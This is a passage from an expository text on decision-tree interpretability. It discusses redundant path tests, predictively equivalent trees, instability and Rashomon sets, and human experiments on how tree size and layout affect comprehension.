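Barceló and colleagues also compared trees with other models. For a model that adds up weighted attributes and compares the total with a threshold, a program can easily find the shortest reason by taking the values that contribute most. For neural networks, even checking a proposed reason is hard. Trees come between the two on this question, although they do better than weighted sums on another that Barceló and colleagues considered. The researchers do not claim that the difficulty of such computations is the right definition of interpretability.

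### How common redundant tests are

Izza and colleagues looked for redundant paths, meaning paths with at least one unnecessary attribute, in decision trees built from 80 public data sets. They built the trees with ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), using pruning, and with an optimal-tree package from the company Interpretable AI, using a maximum depth of six. On average, 46.9% of the paths in the ITI trees and 32.1% of those in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant.

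| Data set | Paths, Interpretable AI | Redundant | Paths, ITI | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 80% | 12 | 50% |
| Spam | 32 | 37% | 72 | 76% |
| Heart disease | 22 | 36% | 8 | 87% |
| Adult incomes | 42 | 33% | 255 | 75% |
| Letters | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | 469 | 25% |

Letters and digits have many classes, which may explain their low figures. Dropping a condition from a path makes other leaves reachable, and with 26 classes those leaves are less likely to predict the original class.

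In redundant paths, usually about 15% to 35% of the attributes were unnecessary, or one or two on a path with six. Redundant paths covered an average of 37.7% of the attribute space for ITI and 20.1% for Interpretable AI, but these figures give every possible combination of values equal weight. Real cases are concentrated in some combinations, so the share that follows redundant paths could be quite different.

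Neither program is CART or C4.5, but *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) also examines 24 example trees from textbooks and surveys. Every tree has at least one redundant path, meaning a path that includes a test the classification doesn't need. These include two of the seven paths in a tree from Quinlan's book on C4.5 and two of the four in the first tree in the CART book. The CART tree classifies heart-attack patients as high risk if their blood pressure fell to 91 or below, or if they are over 62.5 years old and have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. For an older patient with tachycardia and higher blood pressure, the path has three tests, but the blood pressure test is unnecessary because the tree classifies older patients with tachycardia as high risk whatever their blood pressure.

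Even an optimal tree can have paths that test more attributes than they need to. In an optimal tree for tic-tac-toe, six of the eight paths contained redundant tests, and one path tested five squares when two would have been enough. For some rules, every correct tree has such a path. If the class is "yes" exactly when at least one of 20 attributes is 1, any correct tree has a path that tests all 20 and ends in "yes", although the last attribute alone is enough to justify that answer. The order of the tests does not matter, because each 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer attribute.

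### Counting attributes instead of tests

In the 2022 study, a path of 40 tests in a deep tree for a thyroid data set had minimal reasons with only five or six attributes. Comparing these numbers overstates the redundancy, because the first counts tests and the second counts attributes, and a path can test the same attribute more than once. For example, one path for the adult income data has 16 tests, but the data have only 12 attributes.

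Souza and colleagues, as described by Park and colleagues, avoid this by defining *explanation size* as the number of distinct attributes on a path. A path on which age is at most 60, over 30 and at most 45 has three tests but an explanation size of one, because the tests reduce to a single interval. The CART path for a sunny, windy morning with normal humidity has four tests, an explanation size of three, and a minimal reason with two attributes. Explanation size therefore reflects what someone has to remember about a prediction better than path length does, but it still counts attributes that the prediction does not need.

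### Different trees that make the same predictions

The CART and C4.5 trees for the weather data have different shapes, but they assign the same class to every possible morning. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) call such trees *predictively equivalent* in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. Equivalent trees make the same predictions, so those predictions cannot justify treating one tree's order of tests as more meaningful than the other's.

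The order of the tests still affects which values a person needs to look up. Suppose the humidity is missing for a rainy, windy morning. C4.5's tree predicts N without it. CART's tree tests humidity second, so a person following the path cannot get past that test, even though both branches lead to N for this morning.

McTavish and colleagues tested CART trees of depth three by deleting each attribute value with a probability of 50%. They then counted the cases whose class was still certain from the remaining values. Depending on the data set, there were 2.4 to 3.9 times as many of these as cases that could follow their path to a leaf. The additional cases can be classified without estimating the missing values or using a substitute test.

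Equivalent trees can also rank the same attributes in opposite orders of importance. A common measure, *Gini importance*, adds up the Gini gains of all the splits on an attribute, weighted by the share of cases that reach each split. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 1 half the time, and the class is "yes" only if both are 1. The Gini impurity at the root is 0.375. Testing A first reduces it to 0.25, so A has an importance of 0.125. The split on B then removes the remaining 0.25, which makes B twice as important as A. Testing B first reverses the scores. In both trees, the attribute at the root gets the lower score, though most readers would assume it is the more important one.

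With more attributes, importance scores can be almost meaningless. McTavish and colleagues generated data in which the class was "yes" only if ten attributes were all 1, and added two irrelevant attributes. Three equivalent trees gave very different scores to the same attributes, and some necessary attributes scored hardly higher than the irrelevant ones. Measures that depend only on predictions, such as the loss of accuracy when an attribute's values are shuffled, do not have this problem.

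Equivalent trees are common among the good trees for a single data set. McTavish and colleagues listed all trees of depth three or less whose training objective was within 0.02 of the best, and counted how many made different predictions.

| Data set | Near-optimal trees | Distinct sets of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat arrests (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
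| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Many of the duplicates differ only by a final split with the same class on both sides. Even without those, about 930 duplicates remain for the wine data and about 7,300 for the breast cancer data. All these trees come from unchanged data. Altering the data can also produce trees that disagree in their predictions.

McTavish and colleagues remove the duplicates by converting each tree into a short list of alternative conditions. Both weather trees become "P if it is overcast, or sunny with normal humidity, or rainy without wind". The conversion requires solving a hard minimisation problem, and *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) points out that its running time and memory use can grow exponentially. McTavish and colleagues consider the conversion efficient for trees with few leaves.

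### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

Izza and colleagues argue that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. For instance, a doctor who reads an unnecessary condition may pay less attention to the symptoms that decided the prediction. Their solution is to have a program compute minimal reasons from the tree and show them to the reader. On a laptop, removing the unnecessary conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees built with Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for trees built with ITI.

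The remedy answers most of the objection, but it makes the reader more dependent on a program. A reader can check a path's prediction by looking at that path alone, but confirming that "B = 1" is enough requires checking that no leaf with another class can be reached when B = 1, which may involve most of the tree. Showing the full path with the necessary conditions highlighted would let readers both check the prediction and see the shorter reason.

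A minimal reason can also leave out something useful, because it guarantees only the predicted class. The test that separates borrowers with default rates of 1% and 19% is redundant by this definition if both groups get the label "repaid", even though the lender can use it to judge a borrower's risk. In other cases a minimal reason is longer than necessary, because the guarantee covers combinations of values that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Izza and colleagues' 2022 method can exclude such combinations if someone supplies suitable rules.

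A refused applicant may care less about the reason for the decision than about what would change it, which is easier to compute. Barceló and colleagues show that, for a tree with two-valued attributes, a program that works upwards from the leaves can quickly find the fewest values that would have to change to reverse the decision.

A change that alters the tree's prediction may not alter the outcome. In the CART book's example, a drug that slows the heart could move an older patient with normal blood pressure from a high-risk leaf to a low-risk one. The tree doesn't show that the drug would help the patient survive, because a fast heartbeat may be only a sign of the damage that makes death more likely. Similarly, the asthma patients' lower risk came from their treatment. Paths and minimal reasons describe how the model classifies cases. Establishing what causes the outcome would take an experiment,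 or further evidence and assumptions about how the data arose.

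## How much the tree changes when the data change

CART and C4.5 are both *unstable*, which means that small changes in the training data, sometimes to just a single case, can cause large changes in the tree. A reason read from a tree applies only to that tree, and may not hold in one trained on slightly different cases.

### Deleting one Saturday morning

Take the 14 Saturday mornings again and delete morning 12, which was overcast, mild, humid and windy and belonged to class P. With all 14 mornings, outlook scores highest at the root. With the other 13, humidity does, whichever criterion the program uses. (For Gini gain, the outlook test is CART's "overcast or not".)

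| Criterion | Outlook, all 14 | Humidity, all 14 | Outlook, 13 left | Humidity, 13 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.247 | 0.152 | 0.214 | 0.219 |
| Gain ratio | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.138 | 0.220 |
| Gini gain | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.136 |

The deleted morning was overcast, humid and in P. It supported splitting on outlook, because every overcast morning is in P, and counted against splitting on humidity, because most humid mornings are in N. The gain ratios of the two attributes were almost equal before the deletion.

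If C4.5 keeps splitting by gain ratio until every leaf is pure, the 13 mornings give this tree:

```
humidity?
 |-- high ----> outlook?
 |               |-- sunny ----> N
 |               |-- overcast -> P
 |               |-- rain -----> windy?
 |                                |-- true ---> N
 |                                |-- false --> P
 |-- normal --> windy?
                 |-- false --> P
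                 |-- true ---> outlook?
                                |-- sunny ----> P
                                |-- overcast -> P
                                |-- rain -----> N
```

The new tree has eight leaves instead of five, and it always tests humidity first, while the original tested humidity only on sunny mornings. Yet both trees assign the same class to each of the 36 possible mornings.

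CART's new tree also starts with humidity, and has six leaves instead of seven. But it puts overcast, humid, windy mornings in class N, so it misclassifies the deleted morning. It agrees with the old tree on the other 33 of the 36 possible mornings.

Deleting a single morning changes the attribute at C4.5's root in four of the 14 possible cases and changes CART's root test in five, so morning 12 is not a special case.

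### How a near-tie spreads

A greedy program keeps the test with the best score, even if the margin is only 0.001. That test determines which cases go to which branch, so a different test at the root changes the groups that every later test divides. With more data, chance is less likely to change which test scores best at the root, but the lower nodes of a large tree still hold few cases. And if two attributes are equally closely related to the class, as two measures of the same thing might be, which one scores higher depends on chance, however many cases there are.

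A tree's structure can be unreliable even when each split is fairly reliable. A tree with five full levels of two-way tests has 31 tests. *Approximation Trees* (2018) points out that if each test has a 95% chance of recurring when the data change, the whole structure has a 0.95^31 chance, or about 20%. A tree with three tests would recur about 86% of the time.

The same work includes an experiment with trees of this size, built to imitate a random forest. In 100 repetitions with the same forest, a baseline method produced a different structure almost every time, though the comparison was strict and counted two trees as different if a single threshold differed. An alternative method generated more artificial cases, labelled by the forest, until it could choose each split with enough confidence. A few structures then dominated. This works only when a model can label unlimited new cases. It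 makes the tree a more stable description of the forest, but the forest itself still comes from one sample.

### Breiman's account of instability

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, mainly examined how instability affects accuracy. Many methods, including CART's pruning, pick one model from a series by its estimated error. Breiman compared this choice with the one a "crystal ball" would make, which is the model with the lowest true error. With an unstable method, the true error varies erratically from one model in the series to the next, so the best model is harder to find and the expected loss from choosing wrongly is larger.

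Breiman's experiments used linear regression, where selecting a subset of the variables was unstable and shrinking all the coefficients together was stable. He listed CART among the unstable methods without measuring how unstable it was. Five years later, he reported that in his own experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He gave no figure for how different the trees were. His explanation was that many competing models have similar errors, so a small change in the data can change which one is selected.

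### Different tests, similar predictions

Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, give a real example much like the weather data. They used C4.5 to grow and prune a tree from 106 patients' lymph-node records, then added one randomly chosen patient and ran C4.5 again. The second tree had nearly twice as many tests, and only one of its paths applied the same set of tests as a path in the first tree.

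Stability can mean two things. *Agreement* is the probability that two trees assign the same class to a random case. *Region stability* is the probability that they also reach that class through the same set of tests, in any order. If the only path that two trees share receives five cases in 100, their region stability is 0.05, even if they assign the same class to all 100.

Trees can make nearly the same predictions while using different tests. On data from a chess endgame, Dwyer and Holte grew a series of trees from a growing sample and compared each with the last one in the series. When the new cases were chosen at random, the trees had an average error of 1.4% and a region stability of 0.86. When the program instead selected the cases it classified with the least certainty, the error was 1.0% and the region stability 0.64. (These averages give more weight to the larger samples.) With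 errors this low, the trees must have agreed on nearly every position, but in the second series they used different tests for about a third of them. These trees used Kearns and Mansour's splitting criterion, which in this study made C4.5 both more stable and more accurate.

Low error limits how often two trees can disagree, because whenever they disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. Two trees that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases. If each is wrong 30% of the time, they could disagree on up to 60%. So a lender using one of two trees with the same mediocre accuracy may refuse quite different people than if it used the other, and an applicant's result may depend on which tree the sample happened to produce.

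Searching for an optimal tree does not remove this instability. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) reports experiments on trees that predict survival times, in which changes to the training data affected optimised and greedy trees similarly, though the optimised trees were generally slightly more stable.

### The Rashomon set

Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all models whose performance is close to the best. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for trees by the cost that many optimal-tree programs minimise. A tree belongs to the set if:

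```
share misclassified + λ × (number of leaves)  ≤  (1 + ε) × (lowest possible cost)
```

Suppose the best tree has five leaves and an error of 20%, and λ is 0.01. Its penalized error is 0.25. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.275, so the set includes every five-leaf tree with error up to 22.5% and every three-leaf tree with error up to 24.5%.

TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, was the first to list this set completely for small trees on real data. Like the searches for a single optimal tree, it uses bounds to skip trees that cannot qualify. Those searches can lower the limit for qualifying each time they find a better tree, but TreeFARMS has to keep it fixed to avoid losing the near-optimal trees. It saves memory by storing shared branches only once.

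On Monk2, a small artificial data set, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees with an objective value within 10% of the lowest. On the COMPAS data about repeat arrests, it found about a trillion with a smaller penalty per leaf and a limit of 15%. McTavish and colleagues used stricter limits and found far fewer for COMPAS, so these counts depend as much on the chosen limits as on the data. Counting equivalent trees separately also inflates them.

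Xin and colleagues tried to find the same trees by running CART, random forests and an optimal-tree program on many subsets of the data. On Monk2, each method found at most about 20,000 distinct trees, and most of these trees were not good enough to belong to the set. Rerunning CART on resampled data can therefore show that the tree is unstable, but it finds very few of the good alternatives.

The Rashomon set also helps to explain instability. Xin and colleagues prove that if a share *r* of the cases is removed, the new optimal tree was already in the original set, provided that ε is at least 2*r* divided by the lowest objective value. In the example where that value is 0.25, removing 1% of the cases requires an ε of 0.08. Under this condition, the removal changes which of many good trees ranks first. The theorem does not cover CART's trees, because a greedy tree may not be in the set.

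### Listing more trees, faster

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory on larger problems. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists the trees in order of objective value, best first, so a user can stop at any point and keep the best ones found. The program was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gave up the guarantee of a complete list. Before exploring a split, their program PRAXIS quickly builds a good tree below it, and drops the split if that tree exceeds the limit. This can discard a split that a better search would have kept. But on the 22 data sets where they had a complete list for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. On a data set of 5,000 telephone customers, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took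 nearly 35 hours.

Like STreeD, these programs work with yes-or-no questions, usually with only a few thresholds for each numeric attribute. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses all the thresholds. Moving a threshold past ten cases changes the lowest achievable number of errors by at most ten. So if the best tree with one threshold exceeds the limit by ten errors, the program can skip every threshold fewer than ten cases away. On bike-hire data, ArborEnum's exact version took 23 minutes, while SORTeD took 24 hours with the same thresholds.

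Besides changing the number of trees, the additional thresholds revealed attributes that some good trees use and cases on which good trees disagree. The list built with only a few thresholds missed these, so an analyst relying on it could wrongly conclude that all good models agree about an applicant.

### What one tree can support

If a lender uses a particular tree, the tree's paths show exactly how it classifies each applicant, even if small changes in the training data would have produced a different tree.

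Changes in the tree matter more when people use it to learn about the world. Turney (1995), in *Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, describes process engineers who used trees to find out why a factory's yield was sometimes low. They had good reason to think that the causes were fairly constant, but new batches of data from the same process gave radically different trees. The engineers lost confidence in the trees, even though Turney's team could show that the trees predicted well. They were right to doubt the trees as accounts of the causes, because very different trees can all predict well.

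Whether an attribute appears in one tree is thus weak evidence of whether it matters, because close competitors can replace one another. As a stronger test, Xin and colleagues calculated each attribute's importance in every tree in the Rashomon set and reported the lowest and highest values. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often a person went to bars was the most important attribute in all of these trees. In the COMPAS data, attributes based on earlier offences were very important in some of the trees, which is a weaker finding. Both results apply only to trees within the chosen limits on size and loss.

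### Averaging many trees

Breiman's main remedy was to stop relying on one tree. A random forest grows each of its trees with some randomness, for example by considering only a few randomly chosen attributes at each node, so the accidents that shape individual trees partly cancel out in the vote. Breiman's comparison with single CART trees gave these test errors:

| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
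|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

The gain is usually large, though small for diabetes. However, nobody can follow the vote of 100 trees the way the Colorado judges followed a single tree.

### Choosing a stable tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, keep a single tree but choose it partly for its stability. They measure the distance between two trees by pairing up their paths and comparing the ranges of values and the class on each pair. The method then works as follows:

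1. Grow many trees from resampled versions of part of the training data, with various size limits.
2. Grow a second collection in the same way from all the training data.
3. Calculate each second-stage tree's average distance from the first collection.
4. Choose a tree that combines a small distance with high accuracy.

One example compares trees that predict the return of sarcoma tumours, trained first on half the data and then on all of it. Ordinary cross-validated CART produced a tree of depth four with five attributes from half the data, and a tree of depth two with two attributes from all of it. The stable method's two trees used the same attributes, and only one threshold moved noticeably, by about 7% of the attribute's range.

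Across six medical data sets, the most stable tree was on average 38% closer to the first collection than the most accurate tree was. It also had 22% fewer nodes. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the most accurate tree. This difference probably overstates how much AUC is lost by choosing the most stable tree, because Bertsimas and Digalakis seem to have picked the most accurate tree by its score on the test cases. The most stable tree had a higher average AUC than ordinary cross-validated CART on three of the six data sets.

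The method did much less to stabilize which attributes ranked as most important. Over ten divisions of the data, an average of 7.3 different attributes appeared among the top three in the stable trees, compared with 7.7 in the most accurate trees. If the top three had never changed, the number would have been three.

A tree can also easily be stable but useless. A tree with only one test may be identical in every resample and still miss most of the pattern in the data.

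### Reporting how often a split recurs

An analyst can also keep the ordinary tree and show beside each split how often it recurs when the tree is regrown on, say, 100 resampled versions of the data. If we delete each morning from the weather data in turn, C4.5 keeps outlook at the root in ten of the 14 trees. Regrowing the trees takes little computation and the original tree stays readable, but the reader has more to take in.

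The counts can understate or overstate an attribute's importance. Two attributes that carry the same information may each appear at the root half the time, although every tree needs one of them. Selection bias can inflate the counts because it favors attributes with many values in every resample, so they may recur often without being relevant.

The Rashomon Importance Distribution, introduced in 2023, resamples the data, finds all the good trees (the Rashomon set) for each sample, and reports how an attribute's importance varies across them. According to McTavish and colleagues, this makes the importance estimates more stable, but equivalent trees distort them because some models are counted many times, so the duplicates have to be removed first. A person who wants to follow a prediction still has to pick one tree.

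## How size and layout affect people's reading of trees

Researchers use leaf count and path length as proxies for a tree's readability, but testing how good these proxies are requires experiments with people. Researchers have run few such experiments, mostly with small trees.

### Questions about 101 animals

The most detailed experiment is in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016). They used a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, including mammals, birds and fish, with attributes such as whether the animal has feathers, lays eggs or breathes. They chose animals because everyone knows roughly the same amount about them. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves, a depth of 2 to 7, and 2 to 4 branches per test.

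The survey had 98 questions. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question and 17 answered only the first group. The 52 all had a background in computing. Nineteen were experts with doctorates in data mining, 26 were computing students who had taken at least an introductory data mining course, and seven were other IT specialists.

Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

1. *Classify* an animal, given a table of its attributes.
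2. *Explain* what would move an animal to another given class, by sorting the attributes into those that must change, those that must stay the same and those that are irrelevant.
3. *Verify* whether the tree agrees with a statement, such as that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
4. *Discover* the unusual property of a few members of a class. In one tree, most birds reach a leaf for animals that fly and a few reach a leaf for animals that don't.

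| Task | Questions | Average time | Correct, everyone | Correct, experts | Correct, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 17.8 s | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain | 18 | 27.3 s | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Verify | 23 | 15.9 s | 96.0% | similar | similar |
| Discover | 8 | 25.9 s | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

The students could work out a tree's prediction by hand almost without error, so the trees were simulatable in Lipton's sense. They got about one in six answers wrong on the explain task, which requires counterfactual simulation, the kind of reasoning a refused applicant needs. On the discover task, which is closest to what the Colorado judge did with District N, they got more than a third of the answers wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. We therefore can't infer from people's high scores on classifying cases that they can learn something new from the tree.

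### One path or the whole tree

Piltaver and colleagues also measured how the difficulty of a question depends on its *question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer it. A question about an animal that reaches a leaf after one test has a question depth of one, even if the tree has seven levels.

Question depth slowed people more consistently than any other feature of tree structure. In the classify task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which the question depth increased by one step while the number of leaves and branches per test stayed the same. People took significantly longer to answer the deeper question in 13 of them and rated it significantly harder in 16. Accuracy did not change, presumably because the task was so easy that the few mistakes were slips. In the other three tasks, deeper questions tended to produce more wrong answers, but the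 differences were not statistically significant. Some of the extra time in the explain task was spent clicking, because an answer took one click per level.

More leaves also slowed people down, mainly on non-trivial questions. The effect of leaf count was closer to that of question depth in the verify and discover tasks, where people have to look at more than one path.

When people judged a whole tree, leaf count mattered most. The 52 respondents rated 11 trees on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very difficult" to comprehend. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.57 with depth, and 0.17 with the number of branches per test. When trees had nine leaves and three branches per test, people on average saw almost no difference in difficulty between a tree of depth two and one of depth four.

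With only 11 trees, the lower correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.57 runs from about zero to 0.87. The interval for leaves is much narrower, at roughly 0.89 to 0.99.

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two measures that take account of every path. The first adds up the depths of all the leaves. The second adds up the number of branches at each test on the path to a leaf, then sums these totals over all the leaves. Either measure can give more weight to some leaves, such as those that many cases reach. The table lists these measures for the C4.5 and CART trees for the full weather data, next to their correlations with rated difficulty for the animal trees.

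| Measure | C4.5 weather tree | CART weather tree | Correlation, animal trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | 7 | 0.97 |
| Branches along all paths, weighted by share of cases | 4.4 | 5.4 | 0.94 |
| Branches along all paths | 23 | 46 | 0.90 |
| All nodes | 8 | 13 | 0.88 |
| Depths of all leaves added | 9 | 23 | 0.74 |
| Depth | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |

Neither of the new measures did better than counting leaves, but their weights can reflect what a particular reader cares about. For example, a doctor might give more weight to the leaves for a dangerous disease, and so prefer a tree that reaches them in few tests.

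These results largely settle the disagreement between Park and colleagues, who judge a tree by the length of its paths, and van der Linden and colleagues, who count leaves. Path length is the better guide to the effort of following one prediction, and leaf count to how hard the whole tree looks.

Mingers feared that two-way tests make trees harder to read, and the experiment did not settle whether they do. When people compared a nine-leaf tree that had three branches per test with its two-way version, 42% saw little or no difference. Most of the others strongly preferred one of the trees, but they were evenly split over which.

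### Names, drawings and negative statements

Piltaver and colleagues also showed people pairs of trees side by side and asked which was more comprehensible. A score of 3 means one tree is much more comprehensible, and 0 means they are equally comprehensible.

| Preferred tree | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn as a coloured diagram | Printed as plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
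| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Coloured diagram with pie charts | Plainer diagram | 1.10 |
| Shorter branches on the left | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

The way a program displays a tree can therefore matter as much to people as having six fewer leaves. The coloured diagram had an advantage because people had used that style in all the earlier tasks, a bias that Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge. But this bias is unlikely to fully explain why people preferred the diagram to plain text, which was the strongest preference in the survey.

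The trees with meaningful names and those with meaningless names had the same structure, so they were the same size by any measure. The difference between them is like that between a node that tests blood pressure and one that tests "component 7".

The pie charts show the class proportions at each node, and they seem to account for most of the preference for the coloured diagram over the plainer one. They would also let the lender see the difference between the groups of borrowers with default rates of 1% and 19%.

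All these scores are opinions, and people may prefer a drawing that doesn't help them. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, measured performance, but with lists of if-then rules rather than trees. Some visual design features strongly affected how efficiently people read the rules but hardly affected how accurately they read them.

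In the animal survey, people also took longer and made more mistakes when they had to verify a negative statement, and this effect was larger than that of question depth, leaf count or branches per test. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that trees should avoid negative statements too. This seems sensible, but the experiment tested negation only in the statements people had to check, not in the trees. If they are right, CART's "not overcast" is harder to read than C4.5's separate branches for sunny and rain.

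### Why size cannot be the only measure

In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed 50 students pairs of models and asked which model in each pair was easier to understand. The models came from three programs that build trees and three that build rules. On at least one of the two data sets, the students found the more complex models harder to understand.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this study. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, list it among the studies in which larger models could be more interpretable. The result evidently differed between the two data sets. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues suggest in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, an earlier paper on the design of their survey, that a simple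 tree might seem hard to understand because it contradicts what people already know about the subject.

In an experiment by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, also from 2011, business students with no experience of trees, tables or rules answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently when the models were larger. The animal survey found no clear loss of accuracy, perhaps because everyone in it had a background in computing.

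Alex Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper that size is important but should not be the only measure of comprehensibility. Freitas's objections include two that apply specifically to trees: they may contain irrelevant attributes, and their structure can force them to repeat the same branch in several places. Suppose the class is "yes" if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1:

```
A?
 |-- 1 --> B?
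 |          |-- 1 --> yes
 |          |-- 0 --> C?
 |                     |-- 1 --> D?
 |                     |          |-- 1 --> yes
 |                     |          |-- 0 --> no
 |                     |-- 0 --> no
 |-- 0 --> C?
            |-- 1 --> D?
            |          |-- 1 --> yes
            |          |-- 0 --> no
            |-- 0 --> no
```

The tree has seven leaves, but the rule it represents fits in one short sentence. The branch that tests C and D appears twice, and a reader has to notice that the two copies are identical. Another tree with seven leaves might have no repetition and contain much more information, but the two look equally complex if we only count leaves.

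A tree can also be too small, as when pruning reduced the tree for the Swiss heart patients to a single leaf. Tapio Elomaa argued in 1994 that people resist very simple explanations of complex matters. Piltaver and colleagues warn that a program that minimises size may produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. An expert who knows that a disease has several causes might reasonably distrust a tree that tests for only one.

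### When a deeper tree helps

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* that people rated deeper trees higher. Their trees were *surrogates*, simple models that describe the behaviour of a more complicated one. A surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of cases where the two models make the same prediction.

A deeper surrogate tree can be easier to learn from if the extra tests raise its fidelity. Suppose a lender's model refuses all applicants who have a recent default or who have both high debts and no savings. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a recent default. Of the other 800, 240 have high debts, and 144 of those 240 have no savings.

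| Tests in the surrogate | Leaves | Decisions that match the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 2 | 856 |
| Recent default, then high debts | 3 | 904 |
| Recent default, then high debts, then savings | 4 | 1,000 |

Someone who learns the first tree will expect the lender to approve all 800 applicants without a recent default. They will be wrong about 144 of them, and nothing in the tree will show why. The third tree takes longer to read but avoids these errors. Adding more tests would make it even longer to read without improving its predictions.

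This advantage does not apply to a CART or C4.5 tree that makes the decisions itself, because such a tree describes its own behaviour perfectly at any size. A deeper tree may predict more accurately, but it can't be a more faithful account of how the lender decides.

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment at Cardiff University with 57 psychology students. The students learned to predict which of two regions a wine came from, using seven attributes such as alcohol and colour intensity. The researchers told them that an AI system could do this almost perfectly. One group saw no tree, and the others saw a surrogate tree of depth one, two or three. Each student classified 60 wines with feedback and 60 without. The groups with a tree then classified more wines without it.

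The three groups with a tree were about equally accurate, and all were much more accurate than the group without one. Students with the deepest tree took about three times as long per wine as those with the shallowest, and gave higher ratings for their understanding of the AI system and their trust in it. Trust was generally lower with a tree of depth one or two than with no tree at all, perhaps because such a simple explanation seemed implausible for a system that was almost never wrong.

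The higher ratings are weak evidence that the deeper tree improved understanding. Students who used it did not make fewer mistakes, as they should have if it were a much better guide to the wines, although the task may have been too easy to show a difference. The measure of understanding was an average of seven ratings, apparently including how "complete" and "detailed" the tree was, and a deeper tree is bound to score well on those. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students who had worked hard on the deep tree may have persuaded themselves that the system deserved their trust. They expect the benefits of depth to stop at some point, but a maximum depth of three was too low to show where.

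### Trees that people have to remember

The Cardiff students' accuracy fell when the tree was no longer on the screen. This matters if a tree is meant to train people who will later decide without it. In 2018, for example, Sehgal, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed using a tree derived from the judgements of expert endoscopists to help less experienced ones detect precancerous changes in the oesophagus.

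Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, studied how large a decision tree should be when it is used to train people. More rules teach trainees more, but too many overload them. The researchers used various trees to train people to spot suspected cancer cases that needed further tests, and found that comprehension was related to the tree's characteristics. They then built a model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree, and used it to choose trees for training. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification.

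This approach measures how well people understand some trees and uses the results to choose others, so it doesn't need a fixed definition of "small" and can account for whatever properties turn out to affect comprehension. But its predictions are based on people learning particular medical tasks, and applying it to other readers may require new measurements.

### What slows people down in rule lists

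Counting leaves treats all tests as equally hard to read. Lage and colleagues examined which kinds of complexity slow people down the most, using *decision sets* instead of trees. A decision set is a collection of independent if-then rules, so people must find the rules that apply instead of following a path.

The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, but only 367 passed the practice questions and remained in the analysis. The results therefore describe people who were fairly good at this kind of logic. The table shows how much longer a correct answer took in the two settings.

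| Change to the decision set | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 s |
| One more term in the conclusions of the rules | 1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 s, not significant |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the concept had its own name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled out its conditions. The effects of length were statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and none of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so most of the difficulty probably showed up as extra time.

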